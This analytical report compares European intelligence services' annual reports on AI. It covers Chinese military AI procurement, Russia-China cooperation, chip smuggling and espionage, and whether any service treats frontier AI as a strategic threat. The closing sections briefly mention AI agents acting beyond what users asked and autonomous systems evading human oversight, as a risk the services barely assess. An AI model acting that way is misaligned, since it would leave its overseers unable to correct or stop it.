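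The Danish service's most useful information is about Chinese universities. Many have a legal duty to work with the military, and civilian institutions such as Beijing University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences do research with military units on subjects that include AI. This gives the military access to civilian research, but it doesn't show whether the joint work has produced weapons or only conference papers.

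NIS expects China's growing defence budget, which has risen by about 7% a year, to fund new technology and further development of network-centric warfare, in which ships, aircraft and ground units share what they see. AI would help with that, but NIS doesn't mention it in its section on the Chinese army. The closest it comes in the China chapter is a photograph of Megvii's facial recognition software, a policing tool that Chinese security authorities use. The photograph accompanies a passage on espionage.

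MUST's *Annual report 2025* mentions AI in connection with disinformation and with Chinese attempts to take control of companies. Neither is about what an army can do with AI. The Swedish Government's *Skarpt läge* (2026), a description of the security situation for Sweden's total defence, says military power increasingly depends on access to new technology and the ability to apply it. The European services provide reasonable grounds to think China has access to AI, but almost no evidence about how well its army applies it.

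### What the Chinese army is trying to buy

Procurement documents fill part of this gap. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, is based on requests for proposals, in which the Chinese army tells companies what it wants to buy. The requests cover AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. They are explicit about sensitive subjects, such as operations in space and cyberspace and operations to influence how people think.

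Most of the contracts are small, and the army often wants delivery within three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the army is experimenting, building prototypes and improving them quickly. The army is probably also trying to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, because they have AI expertise that shipyards and missile factories lack.

A request for proposals is good evidence of what the army wants but weak evidence of what it has, because some suppliers will fail and some prototypes will never be used. Small budgets don't mean that the effort is unimportant, and the short deadlines are reasonable for software. A few programmers can adapt an existing AI model to a new task in weeks, while a warship takes years and a lot of money to build, even when many people already know how.

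*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that the Chinese army has designed methods and systems that use generative AI for intelligence work, and has likely bought some. The army wants its intelligence staff to work faster, more accurately, on a larger scale and at lower cost. Haver also concludes that the army and the defence industry have very likely built such tools on a mixture of closed and freely available models, including some from foreign companies.

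This reliance on foreign models is only partly a weakness. A foreign company can cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it can't stop an army from running a copy it has already downloaded. The army won't automatically get the next version, however.

DeepSeek gives the Chinese army a domestic alternative with the same advantage. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen tenders from Chinese army bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had also presented a military vehicle, the P60, that ran partly on DeepSeek. A dozen tenders don't show that there is an army-wide programme, and Norinco had good reason to advertise its use of a model that was famous in 2025. A language model is also better suited to interpreting orders or planning a route than to steering around obstacles.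 Still, the Reuters report is much more specific than those of the European services, because it names a model, a product and buyers.

DeepSeek could be an awkward choice for intelligence work, because its censorship can persist in a privately run copy. An officer who wants to know whether the Taiwanese would resist an invasion needs an assessment that doesn't just repeat the official position. The army could retrain the model on its own material, but that only helps if the people who write the material feel free to report bad news. The model could also invent facts, and a mistake in an intelligence summary is harder to notice than one that crashes a program.

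American officials are more definite about the overall trend than the Europeans. FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) says the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese army shows a force that relies more and more on AI and other new technology. Reliance would mean that the army has trouble fighting without these systems, but the contracts that CSET studied look like trials.

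China also cares more about how its military compares with that of the United States than about any absolute measure. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Chinese army measures its ideas and capabilities against the "strong enemy", its term for the United States. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service thinks the army will probably meet Xi Jinping's 2027 deadline for being ready to invade Taiwan, but that it is currently highly unlikely to be able to invade successfully. Even an excellent Chinese targeting program may not change that if American forces have one that is just as good.

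The best evidence of weakness concerns the Chinese military as a whole rather than its computers. NIS writes that the Chinese army lacks combat experience, that its services don't cooperate well, that some of its equipment is old and that many exercises meant to show cooperation are scripted. Scores of leaders in the defence sector have lost their posts in an anti-corruption campaign. Scripted exercises are a particular problem for AI, because a program trained on them learns from battles whose outcome everyone knew in advance, and its advice may be worst when the enemy does something unexpected.

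### What Russia and China can offer each other

Russia has the experience that China lacks. EFIS writes that Western sanctions have led the two countries to greatly intensify their joint research and development, which covers satellite communications, stealth technology, AI, robotics and other new technologies. EFIS doesn't name any projects, laboratories or results.

EFIS adds that Russia and China work together on "cognitive confrontation", which it considers increasingly important in modern war. The term broadly means trying to affect how an enemy's soldiers, leaders and population understand events and make decisions. AI can help with that, and the tenders CSET studied show that the Chinese army wants to use it this way. But EFIS doesn't say that the two countries are developing such AI together.

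The other services support parts of the EFIS account. MIVD writes that Russia increasingly tries to join in China's work on disruptive military technology and that the two cooperate in certain areas, but it does not say whether AI is one of them. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service reports that Chinese companies and Russian universities have helped each other with education and training in drone and aerospace technology. NIS writes that the two countries' development partnership is only just beginning and that both governments try to keep the contents of their defence cooperation hidden. That secrecy could explain why no service names an AI project, but it could equally be because there are very few.

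Joint AI research by Russia and China is plausible but poorly documented. There is better evidence of their cooperation on airborne forces. According to MIVD, a group of hackers revealed in 2025 that Russia had agreed in 2023 to supply China with several dozen vehicles for airborne troops and to train the soldiers who would use them. None of the services describes AI cooperation in comparable detail, with a date, a product and a rough quantity.

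It's easier to see what each side gains from military cooperation in general. Russia gets parts, machines and satellite images that the West won't sell it. NIS calls the Chinese drone industry vital to Russia's attack drones and to its defences against Ukrainian ones. To build self-guiding drones in large numbers, Russia would need cameras, small computers and people who can program them, and China has all of these.

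Russia continuously shares its operational experience from the war with China, including lessons on how to counter Western equipment, according to the Danish service. MIVD says this has become steadily more important to China, whose army has fought very little and is preparing for a possible conflict of its own. For AI, the most valuable thing Russia could share is probably its drone footage. It shows an enormous number of attacks on Western and Soviet-designed vehicles, in all weathers and with people trying to hide, which a company training machine vision could hardly stage. None of the services says that Russia has given China this footage.

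Russia and China have reasons to limit their cooperation. EFIS writes that each thinks the other might make a deal with the United States behind its back. A Russian general might therefore hesitate to give away the best data, and a Chinese company that sells to the West has good reason to avoid a Russian arms manufacturer. China wants to prevent a Russian defeat without becoming a target of Western sanctions, so it adjusts its help to the risk of sanctions. NIS expects that if that risk fell, Chinese industry would contribute much more, for example by supplying more complete systems, and that Russian weapons would then contain components unfamiliar to the West.

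## How do the reports say Russia and China acquire AI technology abroad?

The AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, describes technology as a crown jewel, a weapon and a shield. Dutch companies, universities and government bodies have knowledge and products that foreign states can't get elsewhere at the same level, and the AIVD calls these crown jewels. Technology becomes a weapon when a state uses it for cyberattacks or pressures another country by refusing it access to something it needs. It is a shield when it protects a society, for example when AI takes over part of the defence against hackers.

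The AIVD observes that states use more secret methods as the Netherlands and the EU get better at protecting their most valuable assets from legal but unwelcome purchases. An increase in espionage may therefore partly mean that the legal protection works. *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025), a joint assessment of state threats by the AIVD, the MIVD and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, makes a similar point about sanctions. The AIVD helped to write both publications, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, and neither gives figures that a reader could check. The explanation is still plausible, because a state that can buy a company has little reason to bribe one of its engineers.

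Russia and China use many of the same routes, but mostly to get different things. China wants the chips, machines and people it needs to build AI, along with many other technologies. Most of the Russian cases concern ordinary electronics and machines for making weapons.

### What AI needs and what a missile needs

Training a large language model requires thousands of advanced chips that can do a huge number of calculations at once, and engineers who know how to make them work together. A country that wants to produce such chips also needs extremely precise machines. A missile or a simple drone can use much cheaper chips that read a sensor or control a motor, and these may come from the same factory as the chips in a washing machine. A few products, such as the Nvidia Jetson modules that Ukrainian officers found in Russian drones, can run AI but are far too weak to train a large model.

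| Technology | Main use | What the services write |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training and running AI | AIVD: China is behind the West in making them |
| Chip-making machines | Producing chips of all kinds | *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025*: the Netherlands restricts exports; a Russian engineer is on trial over information from ASML |
| Researchers and engineers | Designing chips and models | AIVD and MIVD: China attracts Western researchers and sends its own to the West |
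| Finished AI models | Direct use, or a basis for new models | AIVD: DeepSeek is a Chinese achievement; no mention of theft |
| Ordinary electronics and machine tools | Weapons and arms factories | Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service: Russian military intelligence buys them through front companies |

The Dutch joint assessment also mentions computer parts and chips that people and companies in the Netherlands delivered to Russian firms in breach of sanctions. It doesn't specify the type of chip, so it is unclear whether any were suitable for AI.

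### Why the Netherlands matters

Chip factories print circuits with light. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then treats the disc with chemicals to keep the pattern in place. It repeats this dozens of times to build the chip layer by layer. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines, so more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit onto each chip.

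ASML, a company in Veldhoven, is the only one that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Chinese factories have many of ASML's older machines, which use 193-nanometre light. The factories can make fairly advanced chips with these, but only by exposing some layers several times, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

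The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to deliver extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and since 2023 it has also required a licence for the most advanced of its older machines. This is an example of technology as a weapon in the AIVD's second sense. ASML's machines are a critical point in the production chain, and the AIVD writes that every country has a strategic interest in having its own technology, or at least control over such points.

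According to *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025*, China responded to the Dutch restrictions by limiting exports of raw materials that the West needs for making chips. The Norwegian Intelligence Service (NIS) estimates that China controls about 60% of the world's extraction of rare earths, a group of metals with useful magnetic and optical properties, and 85 to 90% of the refining. It expects no other country to be able to challenge this position for five to ten years. The Dutch services expect the United States to press its partners harder to follow American technology policy, so the Netherlands isn't completely free to set its own policy, even for its most prized technology.

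It is unclear how much these restrictions slow down Chinese AI. The AIVD notes that DeepSeek surprised the world by matching the most advanced Western programs with less advanced chips. But those chips were American. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's success is evidence that good engineers can do a lot with weaker chips, but it doesn't show that China could have done it without foreign ones. The AIVD's comparison was also more accurate in early 2025 than in the spring of 2026, when NIST found DeepSeek well behind the best American models.

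### Investment and takeovers

A state can acquire a technology by buying the company that has it, or a stake in that company. An investor with a large stake may get a seat on the board and see the firm's plans, and an owner can move designs, machines and production abroad. Most such purchases are ordinary business. The Dutch joint assessment lists takeovers among the open routes, but it lists opaque investments that hide a state's involvement among the illegal ones. The AIVD says its investigations in 2025 gave it insight into disguised investments, but it doesn't name a company or say whether AI was involved.

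NIS describes Chinese investment in mines and in European battery factories. By spreading production over several countries, Chinese companies also spread their exposure to regulation and can avoid it more easily. These investments give China more control over supply chains, but the battery factories don't give it AI technology.

The best-known recent Dutch dispute over a Chinese-owned chip company was also not about AI. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block the company's decisions, because it feared that knowledge and production would leave Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch minister suspended the order. A government can refuse a takeover beforehand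 with fairly little harm to itself, but once the buyer owns factories in two countries, the buyer's government can retaliate.

### Research partnerships and visiting scholars

A research partnership usually begins openly, when a student applies for a doctorate with a scholarship from home or a foreign institute proposes a joint project and offers to pay for part of it. The visiting student or researcher learns to use equipment and methods that published articles describe only briefly, and takes that knowledge home. According to the AIVD and the MIVD, China sends students and researchers to the West to gain knowledge that it can later use in its economy and armed forces. The joint assessment adds that a state can make a scholarship conditional on the student's return.

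Its main example is a Chinese scientist who had studied at the Chinese army's Air Force Engineering University. The scientist earned a doctorate at a Dutch technical university in 2021 with research on hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The research could help with spaceflight or missiles. The scientist then got a permanent post at the air force university. Nothing in the account suggests that the scientist stole anything.

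*Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* counts more than ninety Chinese "(military)" scientists who gained knowledge at Dutch institutions between 2012 and 2022. Because "military" is in brackets, it is unclear how many worked for the army. Even if all did, that would be about nine a year in a country with several thousand Chinese students. A small number can still matter, since a weapons laboratory may need only one person who has mastered a difficult technique.

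The same assessment says that people and institutions with ties to China's military-industrial complex keep approaching Dutch institutions for joint research on dual-use technologies. It gives AI as an example but doesn't describe a project. AI is harder to screen than hypersonic flight because the same image-recognition method can sort tomatoes or find tanks.

Säpo, the Swedish domestic service, also lists technology theft among its main concerns about China. Estonia and Germany have prosecuted people accused of working for Chinese intelligence in cases involving science, though not AI. In 2021, after a KAPO investigation, an Estonian court convicted Tarmo Kõuts, a marine scientist who had worked with a NATO research centre, of spying for Chinese military intelligence. In January 2025 German federal prosecutors charged three Germans with working for China's Ministry of State Security. According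 to the prosecutors, two of them used their own company to arrange a research agreement with a German university, and the first study was on parts for ship engines. The group allegedly also exported a special laser to China without a licence. If the charges are right, the university dealt with a German company and had little chance of knowing that an intelligence service was behind it.

### Hiring people who already know

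According to the Dutch joint assessment, the Chinese government spends enormous sums on programmes that bring highly skilled people to China or get them to work for Chinese interests from abroad. An experienced engineer can be more useful than stolen documents because he or she also knows which approaches failed. Hiring such people is usually legal, but they can't legally take a former employer's secrets with them.

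The most important example for AI involves extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML can't deliver to China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype of one. Some recruits received large signing bonuses and worked under false names. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. Export controls are much less effective at stopping retired engineers from moving to China than at keeping machines out. The prototype fits the MIVD's more general observation that China is building its own production machines with fewer and fewer Western components.

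Sometimes a state's best source is someone who still works for the company, whom the joint assessment calls an insider. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them in its data centres. While still at Google, he was secretly involved with Chinese technology companies, and he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. This is a clear case of someone taking knowledge about how to build AI, but it happened in California, where European services would not normally see it.

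In a Dutch insider case involving Russia, the joint assessment describes a Russian engineer whose trial began in 2024. Prosecutors suspected him of stealing microchip manuals from ASML and sharing them by email, chat and online files. He may have handed over more on short visits to Russia. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia in breach of sanctions. The information may have helped Russian chip technology, but Russia's factories are so far behind that they would probably use it to make ordinary chips long before they could make advanced AI chips.

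The MIVD says that people who help a foreign service may do so unknowingly or under pressure. Since 2025, Dutch prosecutors have also been able to charge people for this kind of intelligence work under a broader espionage law, which may lead to more public cases and therefore better evidence.

### Hacking, and copying a model through its answers

The MIVD sees constant Chinese cyber espionage against the Western defence industry, and thinks China uses the results to learn about its opponents' weapons and to fill gaps in its own technical knowledge. The AIVD writes that China also uses cyberattacks to acquire knowledge for its economy. It found FlowCloud malware on mobile devices of people who had travelled to China for work. The victims worked on subjects of interest to China, so the AIVD thinks espionage was very probably the motive. It doesn't say whether any of them worked on AI.

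An AI company's chip designs and training code are worth stealing, but its models' weights may be the most valuable target. A thief who copied the weights would get the result of months of training on thousands of chips, and could run the model without the developer's restrictions.

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation. Using only paid accounts, it asks another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in the accusation, but it can also see the accounts and their requests. The AIVD's chapter on China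 doesn't mention distillation, and its examples of acquisition involve researchers, students and hackers.

For many purposes, China doesn't need either method. American companies have published the weights of some of their models, and Chinese companies can download these legally.

### Front companies and third countries

Russia can't legally buy many Western goods, so the GRU, its military intelligence service, helps the arms industry get them. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (EFIS), about a hundred GRU officers spend their days on product codes, price quotes and shipping. They find out what a factory needs, look for a supplier and put one or more companies between the two. These companies hide the real customer, repackage the goods and send them through other countries. Some of these companies don't know the goods are under sanctions.

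EFIS describes one Moscow trading company, Neptun Ko, in unusual detail. The company now describes itself on its website as Egyptian, but it is still on the Russian company register. EFIS names at least ten GRU officers among its current and former senior staff and gives their dates of birth. In the first year of the full-scale war, Neptun's director bought more than €500,000 worth of semiconductors and other components through a Chinese supplier, Ardis Trading. That sum would buy fewer than twenty Nvidia H100 chips at roughly €30,000 each, so Neptun was almost certainly supplying electronics to weapons factories rather than equipping an AI data centre.

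Sanctions delay deliveries even when they don't stop them. EFIS traces a machine tool that went from Taiwan to Qingdao in China, where its brand label was replaced. It continued to Russia by rail, the original label was put back, and the customer received it after seven months. An arms factory can tolerate that delay because it may use the machine for twenty years. The same delay would be worse for a buyer of AI chips, since manufacturers release much better ones every year or two.

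Secrecy causes other problems too. Customers complain about poor goods, and some GRU officers inflate prices to pay for a comfortable stay in a place like Hong Kong. Most officers can no longer travel to Western Europe, which used to be one of the attractions of the job. Protection can therefore still be useful even if the AIVD is right that it makes states more secretive. EFIS recommends naming the people who set up front companies, because Russia can easily replace a company but has only a limited number of such experts.

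The use of third countries also makes it harder for honest sellers to know whom they are supplying. A small Dutch manufacturer will probably be much less suspicious of an order from Istanbul than of one from Moscow. In their chapters on weapons of mass destruction, the AIVD and the MIVD name the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China as transit countries.

China is a transit country and also, according to NIS, the most important supplier of dual-use goods to Russia's defence industry. These goods range from raw materials to computer-controlled production equipment. NIS adds that Beijing studies the sanctions on Russia and uses its cooperation with Moscow to test ways around them. What Beijing learns could also help Chinese buyers of AI chips, although NIS doesn't draw that conclusion in this passage.

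EFIS says that North Korea wants "artificial intelligence and data technologies", among many other things, including electric tractors, seeds and a paint that keeps the hulls of warships clean. Some North Korean embassies have science and technology attachés who collect large numbers of scientific articles and buy products through procurement networks. The articles could be quite useful for AI because researchers publish many of their methods openly, but North Korea would still need chips to train a large model.

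### Smuggled AI chips

The best evidence that smugglers use similar methods for AI chips comes from the United States. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and other places for which they needed an export licence. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the money for the scheme came from China. In a related case, prosecutors say a network bought chips through intermediaries, pretended the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Thailand, and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

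At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips. DeepSeek said it needed 2,048 for V3, so a single smuggling network could supply a serious AI developer if most of the chips arrived and went to the same customer. That makes this AI case much larger than any in the European reports.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Purchases that had required smuggling could now be legal with Washington's approval. Chinese companies have also rented computing power from data centres in other countries, which lets them train models without importing chips. A European service that looks only for suspicious shipments would miss these rentals, which in many cases are not crimes.

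### The burden on open research

Warnings about academic espionage also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The AIVD writes that Chinese law obliges individuals, companies and organisations to help with intelligence work if the state asks, and that the state can use this law to pressure Chinese people abroad. Taken literally, this makes every Chinese doctoral student a possible spy, so the law can't help a university decide which applicants to refuse.

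The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, led to charges against a number of academics, and several of these cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it had created an appearance of bias against people of Chinese origin. Such a policy can also defeat its own purpose, since many researchers in Western AI laboratories grew up in China. If they return because they feel unwelcome, China gets their knowledge without having to recruit them.

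The Dutch services partly accept this, writing in their joint assessment that exchanging technological knowledge is economically important as well as risky, and that the right balance remains hard to find. The AIVD suggests that organisations first decide which knowledge they must keep under their own control. A university that has done so can protect two or three laboratories and leave the rest open.

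This works better for lithography than for AI. Few people know how to build ASML's machines, and the company can keep its drawings secret. AI researchers publish many of their best ideas, and a student can try them out on a rented computer. It is also hard to predict which idea will matter to an army.

Universities can still check an applicant's employer, funding and previous institution, which are more informative than nationality. The hypersonics researcher came from a university that belonged to the Chinese army, and presumably mentioned this in the application. Checking this would have alerted the host university to possible military use without putting other Chinese applicants under suspicion.

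## Does any report treat frontier AI as a strategic threat in itself?

When the services write about AI, they mostly describe how Russia and China use it or try to get it. But the most capable models could also be dangerous whoever has them. A country with much better AI than its rivals might gain a military or economic lead that they couldn't make up. A very capable system might also act against its developers' wishes, and they might be unable to stop it.

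None of the main passages on AI in the newest annual reports fully assesses either danger. The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, comes closest, with a few sentences on an approaching technological revolution and on nuclear weapons. Dutch ministers have written more directly about frontier models since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to one that was unusually good at hacking. They wrote mostly about cybersecurity and dependence on foreign suppliers.

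### A test with five levels

Statements about AI in these reports fall into five levels, depending on what the danger is:

1. Content: AI produces text, pictures, sound or video, for example for propaganda.
2. Attacks: AI makes a cyberattack or another hostile act faster, cheaper or larger.
3. Weapons: AI is part of a weapon, or helps someone to design or command one.
4. Acquisition: AI, or something a country needs to build it, is a prize to buy, copy or steal.
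5. Power in itself: AI is a capability that could shift power between states or escape human control, whoever develops it.

A higher-numbered level isn't necessarily more dangerous. A fake video on the day before an election could do more harm than a catastrophe that never happens. A statement can also belong to more than one level. For example, EFIS (Välisluureamet in Estonian) warns that DeepSeek's users help train Chinese AI and get distorted answers in return, which involves both acquisition and content.

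For "power in itself", it matters whether a service has assessed the threat or only mentioned it in passing, because it is easy to write that AI will change the world. In an assessment, the service explains how the harm would come about and gives some indication of its likelihood or timing, so readers can check the claim later. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service does this in its pages on quantum computers.

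The MIVD writes more about AI and the balance of power than the other services do, but its report on 2025 does not use the terms "general AI", "superintelligence" or "loss of control", which people who worry about AI as a power in itself often use. General AI means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, and superintelligence means one that is far better than people at nearly all of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or switch it off.

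For each service's latest annual report, the table shows the main levels and the statement that comes closest to treating AI as a power in itself.

| Service | Main levels | Nearest statement | What kind of statement is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIVD | Attacks, weapons | A technological revolution is coming, and AI could affect nuclear decisions | Passing remarks within a wider assessment |
| Norwegian Intelligence Service | Content, weapons | AI widens the possibilities for biological weapons | Short explanation without a likelihood |
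| EFIS | Content, attacks, acquisition | Mismanaged AI can harm society as a whole | Introduction to advice for organisations |
| AIVD | Attacks, acquisition | Every country has a strategic interest in its own technology or in control over critical points | General judgement about technology |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service | Weapons | Progress in AI and two other fields would give China military advantages | General judgement about China |
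| Säpo | Attacks | AI strengthens those who wish to harm Sweden | Passing remark |
| PST | Content, attacks | AI will play "a key role" in state cyber operations in 2026 | Forecast about hackers |
| KAPO | Content | Russia wants chatbots to repeat its positions | Judgement about Russia's aims |
| MUST | Content, acquisition | AI matters in disinformation and in Chinese attempts to control companies | General remarks |
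| BfV | Content | Authoritarian states use AI to intimidate opponents abroad | General remark |

In most of the reports, the danger depends on a hostile state or hacker. KAPO warns mainly about Russian propagandists using AI, and Denmark's service is concerned about progress in AI because China would benefit. The MIVD, NIS and EFIS each make at least one point about AI that would hold without Russia or China.

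### A technological revolution

In its section on the Russian threat, the MIVD writes that the world is on the eve of a technological revolution in AI, quantum computing and bioscience, whose consequences are still impossible to foresee. The sentence doesn't mention a hostile state, so the AI behind this revolution could also come from an American company or a Dutch university.

The sentence is part of an argument about how a war between Russia and NATO might start by accident. The MIVD lists several things that kept the Cold War fairly stable: two clear blocs, working arms control, a shared understanding of deterrence, and regular formal and informal talks. It considers most of these missing today. It also points to the technological revolution and to Russia's use of sabotage and other means just below the threshold of open conflict. The MIVD concludes that there is a real risk of unintended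 escalation, which would be hard to control.

AI could add to this risk. If both sides have software that finds targets within seconds, a commander may feel it is too dangerous to wait for a phone call to the other side. Neither side would know how well the other's software works or what mistakes it makes. The MIVD doesn't say whether it has anything like this in mind.

It also groups technologies at very different stages of development. A quantum computer that can break today's encryption doesn't exist yet, so "on the eve" is a reasonable description there. But Russian hackers were already automating attacks with AI in 2025, as the MIVD writes a few pages later. A reader would want to know which consequences of AI the MIVD already sees and which it expects next. The claim that nobody can foresee them is probably true, but no later event could disprove it.

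In a chapter about its own organisation, the MIVD describes a growing struggle for technological dominance, in which countries try to get ahead and to deny technology to others. It expects a technological lead to become increasingly decisive in the coming years. It also writes that foreign and domestic threats are becoming entangled, and that the rapid advance of technologies such as AI intensifies this.

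This is close to the idea that AI could shift power between states, but the MIVD uses it mainly to explain its own plans. It is centralising its data processing, setting up its first internal AI applications and, together with the AIVD, trying to become a technological leader. The MIVD explains why it wants better AI, but not what might happen to the Netherlands if another country had far better AI than everyone else.

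The MIVD's public report devotes one sentence to the AI revolution. A fuller public account would suit the service's goals, since its plan for 2024 to 2030 includes explaining the implications of disruptive technologies to the people who use its intelligence. It may well have done this for AI in secret.

### AI and nuclear decisions

The MIVD is a little more specific about nuclear weapons and describes several worrying events in 2025. Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, ended its pause in deploying ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and probably stationed its new Oreshnik missile in Belarus. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. The MIVD concludes that a new nuclear arms race has begun and will be harder to restrain than the Cold War one.

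It gives three reasons: there is no effective system of arms control, China may become a third nuclear superpower, and technology is changing. After the third, it mentions in brackets the potential effects of AI and quantum computing on nuclear decision-making.

The MIVD doesn't say what those effects are, but one concerns the few minutes that officers and political leaders have to decide whether a possible missile launch picked up by satellites or radars is real. AI could help them by sorting the signals more accurately, but it could also raise a false alarm that nobody has time to question. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system might find that judgement harder.

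The MIVD makes part of this argument. Shortly before the sentence about AI, it warns that missiles such as Oreshnik are very destabilising in a crisis, partly because they leave so little warning time. Having less time gives a government good reason to rely more on computers, but the MIVD doesn't connect its warning about missiles to what it says about AI.

AI might also help a country find an enemy's hidden weapons. The Norwegian Intelligence Service explains that nuclear powers keep submarines and mobile launchers so that they can strike back after a nuclear attack. This works only if some of them survive. If AI became very good at detecting submarines in noisy underwater recordings, the country that owns them might build more weapons or keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. This would shift the balance of power even if AI played no part in firing a weapon.

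AI that could find submarines would be a strategic threat in the full sense, but it's uncertain how soon this will be possible, if ever. An assessment would have to consider that the sea is noisy, submarines are quiet, and a better program can't find a sound that no microphone has recorded.

NIS covers much the same nuclear developments as the MIVD but doesn't mention AI in its pages on strategic weapons. Those pages cover the end of the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, new Russian missiles, and the growth of China's arsenal from more than 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600 at the start of 2026. The two services don't necessarily disagree, because the MIVD writes only of AI's potential effects, and NIS may have considered the warheads more important.

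The subject the MIVD raised is a familiar one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The MIVD gives reasons for its judgement about the arms race. AI is the reason it explains least, and its conclusion would still stand without the words in brackets.

### AI and biological weapons

NIS discusses AI and biological weapons in its chapter "A global technology and arms race". It writes that advanced biotechnology, AI and large amounts of data together make it possible to design new harmful substances and microorganisms, and that this could weaken some existing safeguards. It also warns that states could misuse collections of genetic and health data, although the same data will help medicine.

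The NIS passage is more of an assessment than the MIVD's sentence about a revolution, because it outlines what AI would change. It also begins with what the technology makes possible, before mentioning states. A successful biological weapon could endanger a whole society, so the passage meets an important part of the definition of a strategic threat.

But NIS doesn't say how likely any of this is or when it might happen, and it doesn't claim that Russia or China has used AI in this way. It says both can already produce such weapons. Russia still has the expertise and facilities, while China has research institutions with military ties, large investments in biotechnology and experience from earlier programmes. NIS doesn't estimate how much AI would add to these capabilities. The addition might be small for an experienced state laboratory, at least at first. It could be larger for people with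 less training, but the passage is about states and doesn't mention terrorists.

It is also unclear which kind of AI NIS means. It could mean the specialised programs scientists use, which have learned from biological data, or frontier models, which answer questions about biology among many other subjects. Governments will gain only a little from restricting frontier models if specialised programs are the main problem, but developers' safeguards matter a great deal if frontier models can guide an inexperienced person through difficult work.

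NIS finished its report before the later 2026 models came out. On a strict reading, its passage belongs under "weapons" because the danger it describes, though potentially enormous, is that AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

### EFIS's five risks

EFIS devotes a separate chapter, "What should we know about AI risks?", to five risks: data leaks, faulty training, cyberattacks, misinformation and manipulation. The chapter is in the part of the report about protecting classified information, and it is most useful to someone deciding whether colleagues may paste a confidential document into a chatbot.

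EFIS illustrates the risk of data leaks with Samsung employees who entered trade secrets into a chatbot in 2023. Its example of faulty training is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into racist and sexist replies within 24 hours. For manipulation, it cites the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a company used data to build psychological profiles of voters.

EFIS recommends keeping classified information out of training data, testing AI in closed environments, recording what it does and limiting its access to sensitive systems. It also says that people should check AI's answers, that high-risk systems need continuous human oversight, and that AI-generated material should be labelled.

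Two of the five risks don't require an enemy, since an employee can leak a secret by accident and a developer can train a model badly. In this respect, EFIS departs further than most of the other services from the usual picture of AI as a new tool for hostile states.

But the damage in its examples is limited. Losing trade secrets hurt Samsung but didn't shift power between states. Tay, from 2016, was far simpler than today's models. Microsoft took it offline almost immediately, so it is a poor example of an AI system escaping control. Cambridge Analytica's influence on voters is disputed, and the affair predates modern chatbots.

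The most extreme AI risk that EFIS describes is misinformation. It writes that, in extreme cases, AI can imitate influential people and make them appear to give false instructions. That could be very serious in a war. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, but viewers soon recognised that it wasn't real. A more convincing video, released when the president couldn't be reached, might do real damage. Even then, the threat would come from someone using AI to make content rather than from the AI itself.

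Some of EFIS's advice would also help against loss of control, which the chapter doesn't discuss. An AI agent that can send emails and change files might do something its user never asked for. Restricting its access would limit the damage, and a record of its actions would help the user discover what it had done. EFIS recommends these measures because of leaks and hackers.

In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic service, MI5, said in an annual speech on threats that the service also had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He warned against hype, and he neither predicted a disaster nor estimated how likely one was. His reference to AI as a power in itself was still much clearer than anything in the annual reports' main passages on AI.

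### What changed between editions?

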